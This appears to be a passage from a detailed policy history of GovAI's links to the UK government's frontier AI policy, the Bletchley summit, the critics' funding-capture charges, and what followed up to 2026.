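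In the guide, the UK government thanked four Oxford academics and nine organisations, including GovAI, CLTR, RAND and the Alignment Research Center, for contributions such as commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and suggesting practices. This is the best official evidence from 2023 that GovAI advised the government on a particular text, although the guide doesn't attribute individual suggestions. The government also showed the document to the companies before publishing it. Officials had settled the nine headings by early October, since Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces answers on nine areas from a letter dated 5 October.

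The guide suggests that a company tell the government about a model before training, during training and at release, and that the first report include the maximum compute, its location and its provider. Mulani and Whittlestone had proposed almost the same schedule and much the same information on GovAI's blog in June. The companies' July promises did not include reporting compute before training. Whittlestone worked at CLTR, which the government also thanked, so the idea could have come through either CLTR or GovAI.

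Officials also used the phrase "structured transparency" for ways to monitor users without invading their privacy. Trask, Bluemke, Garfinkel, Dafoe and others had used it in the title of a 2020 paper. The phrase is distinctive enough that officials probably borrowed it, but they may have got it from Trask's OpenMined, by then a partner of the taskforce.

Officials knew of *Frontier AI Regulation* and cited it in a footnote, but to support the minor point that some training data can make a model more dangerous, not for the definition of frontier AI or for licensing. They also took a much softer position. *Frontier AI Regulation* urged the government to consider licences and enforcement powers, while the government called its guide a "potential menu" for a few companies and insisted that it was not recommending any particular combination of practices.

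GovAI and the government were closer on open-source models. In a report that Elizabeth Seger and others published that autumn, GovAI's researchers argued that the risks of openly releasing some highly capable models might soon outweigh the benefits. The government's guide notes that a company cannot recall a model after making it open source, and that the benefits to researchers may sometimes outweigh the risks. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries*, the chair of one discussion recorded the same concern about recall and added that the subject needed an open debate. Clifford named open-source models as one of the questions the summit had left unanswered.

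### GovAI at Bletchley Park

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) attendance list, updated on 31 October, includes GovAI among 46 organisations under academia and civil society. It also includes Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder. Places were limited, with about 100 participants planned and around 150 attending. But the list also includes critics of the government's approach, such as the AI Now Institute, so GovAI's inclusion shows only that officials thought it worth inviting. The list names organisations but not the people who represented them.

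GovAI states in its annual report that it "offered remarks at the summit itself", without naming the speaker, the session or the subject. Much of the first day consisted of closed discussions, and Clifford declined to tell MPs what individuals had said in them. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports participants' suggestions without attribution. Several go further than the government's position. Some participants wanted to put the voluntary commitments on a legal footing, and some wanted governments to test models during training. Others discussed treating a model as dangerous until its developer proved it safe. The suggestion to put the commitments on a legal footing resembles *Frontier AI Regulation*, but by November many other people at Bletchley held the same view.

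GovAI is also the only source for its memos to British policymakers. It has not published them or given their dates, recipients or number. They may well have been useful, since the acknowledgement in the guide shows that officials were asking GovAI for comments that autumn. Officials could also have read an idea in a memo before GovAI published it in a blog post, so the dates of GovAI's public documents may not show when officials first heard its ideas.

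Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues called the first summit "largely a success" in their post *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*. One of the six co-authors, Ben Clifford, had worked with the government on that summit.

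## September 2023 to 2026: the argument over influence, and what remained of the links

Garfinkel and his colleagues thought the Bletchley summit had largely succeeded, but many journalists and campaigners thought it had focused on the wrong thing. Some argued that donors close to effective altruism had funded a network of researchers, that members of the network had moved into Whitehall, and that Sunak's government had therefore turned its attention from the harm AI was already doing to catastrophes that might never happen. Politico reported in September 2023 on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" over Sunak's AI agenda, and by the end of October the accusations included names and sums of money.

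### The charge

The most detailed version of the argument is *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that works on democracy and disinformation. It examines members of the taskforce one by one. Paul Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave $30 million to his employer, OpenAI. He was also living with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who later advised ARC, Christiano's organisation and one of the taskforce's partners. David Krueger had received five grants totalling $2.34 million from funders linked to effective altruism, and had helped to arrange another $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy for Bengio's institute in Montreal. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), a shorter account of the same investigation, describes Krueger as receiving the money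 "personally", though research grants to a professor mostly pay for students and equipment.

The Citizens found just as many ties to companies. Two founders of DeepMind, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in Matt Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. Google had promised Bengio's institute a total of $10 million since 2016. The Citizens argued that large technology companies liked talk of a distant apocalypse because it drew attention away from their present failings and helped them shut out smaller rivals. In its view, effective altruists supplied the philosophy, and that philosophy and the companies' interests together explained the summit's agenda.

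GovAI appears in neither piece, but its history strengthens the argument. Open Philanthropy was GovAI's largest funder and FHI's most important one. A minister in the summer of 2023 could have consulted a professor, a safety laboratory and a policy centre and mistaken their agreement for three independent opinions, when the same few donors had supported all of them. On this account, nobody had to be dishonest. The donors looked for people who already took catastrophic risk seriously and paid them to spend years on it, so these were the experts a government found when ChatGPT alarmed it. Others had spent those years on biased hiring software, but the organisers left bias to other forums.

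On 30 October, the day the Byline Times article appeared, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) announced the letter for the campaign Connected by Data, which had coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories wanted ministers to attend to people whom an algorithm had sacked or unfairly profiled for a loan. They blamed the companies that built frontier systems and now sought "to shape the rules". The announcement supports the complaint about the summit's subject and guest list, but not The Citizens' full explanation of them, because it does not mention effective altruism. The guest list was also a little wider than the letter implied, since the AI Now Institute signed the letter and had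 a place at Bletchley.

Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* singled out two signatories who had once been close to ministers. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, and Neil Lawrence had led the group that wrote its April briefing. People with a good claim to have suggested the taskforce were protesting six months later about the summit that had developed around it. This is better evidence that one group of advisers had lost its place than anything in The Citizens' list of grants, but it does not show who replaced that group or why.

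A harsher version came in December, when Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) claimed that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". Its columnist attributed their respectability to money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy.

### What GovAI's accounts can settle

GovAI drew on $4.2 million of donations in 2023, some of them promised in earlier years, and spent $3.9 million. Its main costs apart from staff were overheads ($1.1 million) and travel and venues ($200,000). GovAI named Open Philanthropy as its largest funder to date and expected a new commitment from that funder to cover most of GovAI's costs for the next two years. The other large donors that year were the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and a donor GovAI did not name. Small donors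 gave just over $100,000 in total.

GovAI itself published the funding chain but not how much each donor gave, so Open Philanthropy's share of the 2023 money is unknown. GovAI spent about £3 million that year, roughly 3% of what the government had promised the taskforce. The small sum is a weak defence against claims of influence, since a memo costs very little to write and can affect policy if the right official reads it.

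The accounts do not show whether a donor ever chose a conclusion, but GovAI's list of publications for the year is more informative. Most of its policy work concerned the most capable models, as the critics would expect. But the list also includes a paper on criminals using language models to write targeted phishing emails, one on the concentration of the AI market in a few companies, and testimony to the US Senate about jobs. At least one former fellow left the network to work for the AI Now Institute.

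| Part of the charge | What is documented | What the critics inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Open Philanthropy was GovAI's largest funder and supported some of Krueger's research | Donors decided what ministers heard |
| Posts | Christiano and Krueger worked with the taskforce, and Leung joined it in October 2023 | The government chose them for their beliefs, and they set the agenda |
| Framing | In May 2023 Sunak put his name to a statement about "existential threats"; the summit left bias and job losses to others | The network caused the change |
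| Exclusion | More than 100 groups and experts protested, including former leaders of the AI Council | The organisers kept critics away to protect the agenda |

The dates are evidence against the third inference. The government first named Christiano and Krueger in September, more than three months after ministers had begun to talk about existential threats, and announced Leung's appointment two days before the summit. Clifford was in place early enough to have had an influence, but The Citizens' evidence about him concerns investors in his company, not effective altruism. If the network changed Sunak's mind in the spring, it did so from outside the government, and no public record shows GovAI giving ministers such advice in that period.

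### The replies

The taskforce had promised in its first progress report that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest. Byline Times asked the department what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but got no answer. The department may have had a good answer, but it had also kept its agreement with Hogarth secret, so it could not fairly complain if journalists assumed the worst.

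Sunak answered the larger complaint in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said that the existential risks of AI were nothing "people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be extremely serious if they came about. Dafoe had made the same argument in 2017, that a danger need not be likely to deserve attention. Sunak also pointed out that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. This was a reason to build a public body, and someone captured by those organisations would have been unlikely to stress it. In the same speech he refused to rush into regulation because, he said, nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet understand.

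That refusal counts against the idea that GovAI's circle had captured Sunak. In July, Anderljung, Leung and their co-authors had asked governments to consider licensing the developers of the most dangerous models. Sunak shared their concern but did not adopt licensing. His refusal fits much better with The Citizens' other suspicion, that the companies had influenced him, because they left Bletchley with voluntary tests and no new legal duties.

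GovAI does not seem to have answered the charge directly, and The Citizens' investigation had given it no reason to. In its report on 2023, GovAI did concede that it relied on a small number of funders and promised to find more.

By 2025 the charge was coming from an opponent of regulation. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the poll to show the effect of one foundation's grants, and four years before ChatGPT an overwhelming majority of Americans told GovAI's pollsters that AI needed careful management. Sacks, who has long wanted almost no rules for companies,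 believes the donors are sabotaging the technology industry. That is hard to reconcile with the charge from The Citizens, who wanted more rules and believed the same donors were serving the technology companies.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes a milder, more defensible claim. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), it accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to focusing only on AGI. It argues that effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. This is a complaint about proportion, so it does not depend on anyone having been captured.

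### What researchers have found about expert influence

People who share training and friendships can act alike without conspiring. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for the field, summarises a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues. The researchers observed the community's online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and described it as an "epistemic community", political scientists' term for a network of experts who share beliefs and methods, and to whom officials turn when they are unsure what to do. Close ties and a common jargon help such a group present a consistent position, but heavy reliance on trust and reputation also makes its members more likely to share the same mistakes.

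This is good evidence for the critics' account of how the group works, and for its "outsized policy sway" in general. It is weaker evidence about any single decision, because Ahmed and colleagues studied the community, not the ministers it advised. The proposed code would require researchers to share their work publicly, so that outsiders could check it and earn a say. GovAI's 2023 advice would probably not meet that requirement, since its memos to British officials remain unpublished.

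Other academics have examined the companies. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, researchers at four universities analysed news articles about large international AI events and identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to act in the interest of corporations. They compared the methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. For Bletchley, the evidence for the corporate explanation is simpler than the evidence for the other explanation. Three chief executives met Sunak two weeks before he announced the summit, and according to one press report they proposed it. But it is easier to find attempts to influence a government in news coverage than to tell which attempts worked. The two explanations also overlap, since the executives signed the statement on extinction and Open Philanthropy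 had given money to OpenAI.

### GovAI becomes larger and more independent

In 2024 GovAI separated from Effective Ventures, the charity that had provided its legal identity. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes two resulting organisations, an American charity and a British non-profit company that the American one controls. The advisory board became a formal board of directors, and Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra left it. Under the 2021 plan, Dafoe, who worked for DeepMind, and Cotra, who worked for GovAI's main funder, would have gained real power over the organisation at this point. GovAI considered dozens of candidates as new directors and chose Ding, its own former specialist on China, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had once managed FHI. They joined Ord, McCauley and Toner. The new board had weaker ties to the companies and the funder than the old one, but its ties to the people who had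 started the field were no weaker.

| | Spending | Full-time staff at year's end | Fellows | Applications for fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9 million | About 20 | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | $6.07 million | 30 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | $11.9 million | 40 | 81 | 18,000 |

Garfinkel's introduction to the 2025 report gives 74 fellows for that year, but 81 fits the growth rate stated later in the report. GovAI had about 28 applicants for each place in 2023 and more than 200 in 2025. This selectivity makes it even harder for an outsider to judge from the fellows' later success what the three months taught them.

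GovAI made slow progress on its promise to find more donors. It had expected to hire a fundraiser in 2024, and a year later it expected to hire one in 2025. Its named institutional funders for 2025 were Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also came out of effective altruism. The grounds for distrusting GovAI's funding in 2023 therefore still applied.

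In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London, partly to be nearer to policymakers. On 10 November it held an event to mark two years since the Bletchley summit. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, and Leung, then the Prime Minister's AI adviser, spoke there. The panel included Nitarshan Rajkumar, the first frontier AI researcher in DSIT, who had moved to Anthropic, and Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the Prime Minister on AI.

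Some of these guests had also become co-authors. Rajkumar and Krueger helped write a 2024 GovAI paper on ways for outsiders to see what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) are doing. De Zoete co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) with Garfinkel, Anderljung and others, and by 2026 he was a director of the AI Security Institute. These ties are public, but they all date from after the decisions of 2023. Working on the same problems brought the two groups closer, and the friendships of 2025 are not evidence that they were close in the spring of 2023.

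The institute and GovAI also worked together directly. In 2024 they published research on safety cases, which other dangerous industries already use. A safety case is a report in which a developer sets out a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One GovAI paper gave an example for hacking, in which the developer argues that its model can go on sale because it is not good enough at cyberattacks to add much risk. That argument holds only while the model is bad at hacking, so the developer would need a different one for more capable successors. That November the two organisations held a conference on company safety frameworks, with 100 participants and 51 papers. GovAI also lent staff to the institute and to DSIT that year.

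GovAI also continued to place people at the institute. It lists the institute among the destinations of both its fellows and its Research Scholars in 2025, and reports that about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. As in 2023, it did not publish the names or number of people who went to the institute.

### An institute with a narrower remit

Ritchie and colleagues credit Britain with creating the first state body of AISI's kind and giving it far more public money than the European Union or the United States gave theirs. AISI outlasted the government that founded it. Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

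This was close to the opposite of what the signatories of the open letter had wanted. They had asked for attention to the everyday harms of AI, and a Labour minister removed one of the best known from the institute's list. But the change did not favour GovAI's original concerns either. "Security" more naturally covers a terrorist using a chatbot than the slow loss of human control that Dafoe wrote about in 2018, although the institute could still study both.

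Meanwhile the governments that had gathered at Bletchley were losing interest in AI safety. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* gives the change from an "AI Safety Summit" to the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025 as the best illustration, and lists changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said in Paris that he had not come to talk about safety. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration on the grounds that it was too vague about global governance and did not deal with national security well enough. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* presents the refusal and Britain's continued funding of the institute as a possible sign that Britain meant to defend the legacy of Bletchley. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International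 Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a sharp turn in British policy, with consequences for AI safety worldwide.

The Bletchley report on the science of AI safety also continued. Garfinkel and his GovAI colleague Sam Manning helped write the 2025 edition, so GovAI contributed to at least one lasting product of the summit. Narayan's foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* begins with economies, public services and scientific progress, then turns to Britain's commitment to the institute.

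GovAI spent three times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while politicians' interest in its main subject fell. If donors' money had been driving policy, spending and interest should have risen together. The comparison is rough, because the companies were also spending more and the US government had changed its position, but it suggests that in 2023 GovAI benefited from officials' concern more than it caused it.

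### The regulator that Britain did not create

Kyle was in opposition at the time of Bletchley, and he responded to the declaration by calling for binding requirements on companies developing powerful AI. After the 2024 election his government promised a law for the developers of the most powerful models. GovAI and CLTR held a workshop on the expected bill that October.

GovAI's ideas about such a law had become less strict by then. In 2023 its researchers had discussed licences. In a 2024 paper, Schuett, Anderljung and three colleagues compared writing requirements as principles or as rules. A principle might require only that AI systems be safe and secure, and leave the developer to work out how. A rule would prescribe the exact protocol for testing a model's dangerous abilities. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and may make a bad method a legal requirement.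 The researchers advised choosing between the two for each requirement and becoming more specific over time.

Ritchie and colleagues applied this to Britain in July 2025 and proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for advanced AI development. Peter Wills, also of GovAI, argued that year for supervision, in which a regulator monitors a few companies, much as bank supervisors do, instead of waiting for one to break a rule. Both proposals suit a field where nobody yet knows the right tests, but they need a regulator with enough skilled staff to challenge the companies' judgement. Britain had more such staff than most countries, but they worked at an institute with no power to compel anyone.

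No such regulator existed when the report came out. Extending the institute's life had needed only money and a minister's agreement, and companies had reasons to like a well-run public laboratory that tested their models for free. A law would have needed time in Parliament, and it would have imposed duties on American companies while ministers were courting investment and the US government was hostile to regulation. GovAI could supply the trained people and methods the institute wanted, but it could not make a reluctant government pass a bill.

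The European Union had already passed its AI Act, and Anderljung served as a vice-chair in drafting the Act's code of practice, which sets out how developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can meet their legal obligations. There is no record of anyone at GovAI holding a similar named, public role in writing a regulatory text in London.

MPs continued to press the government on AI. In March 2026 a cross-party group of them, encouraged by campaigners who want binding rules for the most powerful systems, proposed an amendment on AI to a government bill. The government's 7 September update on AI policy listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.
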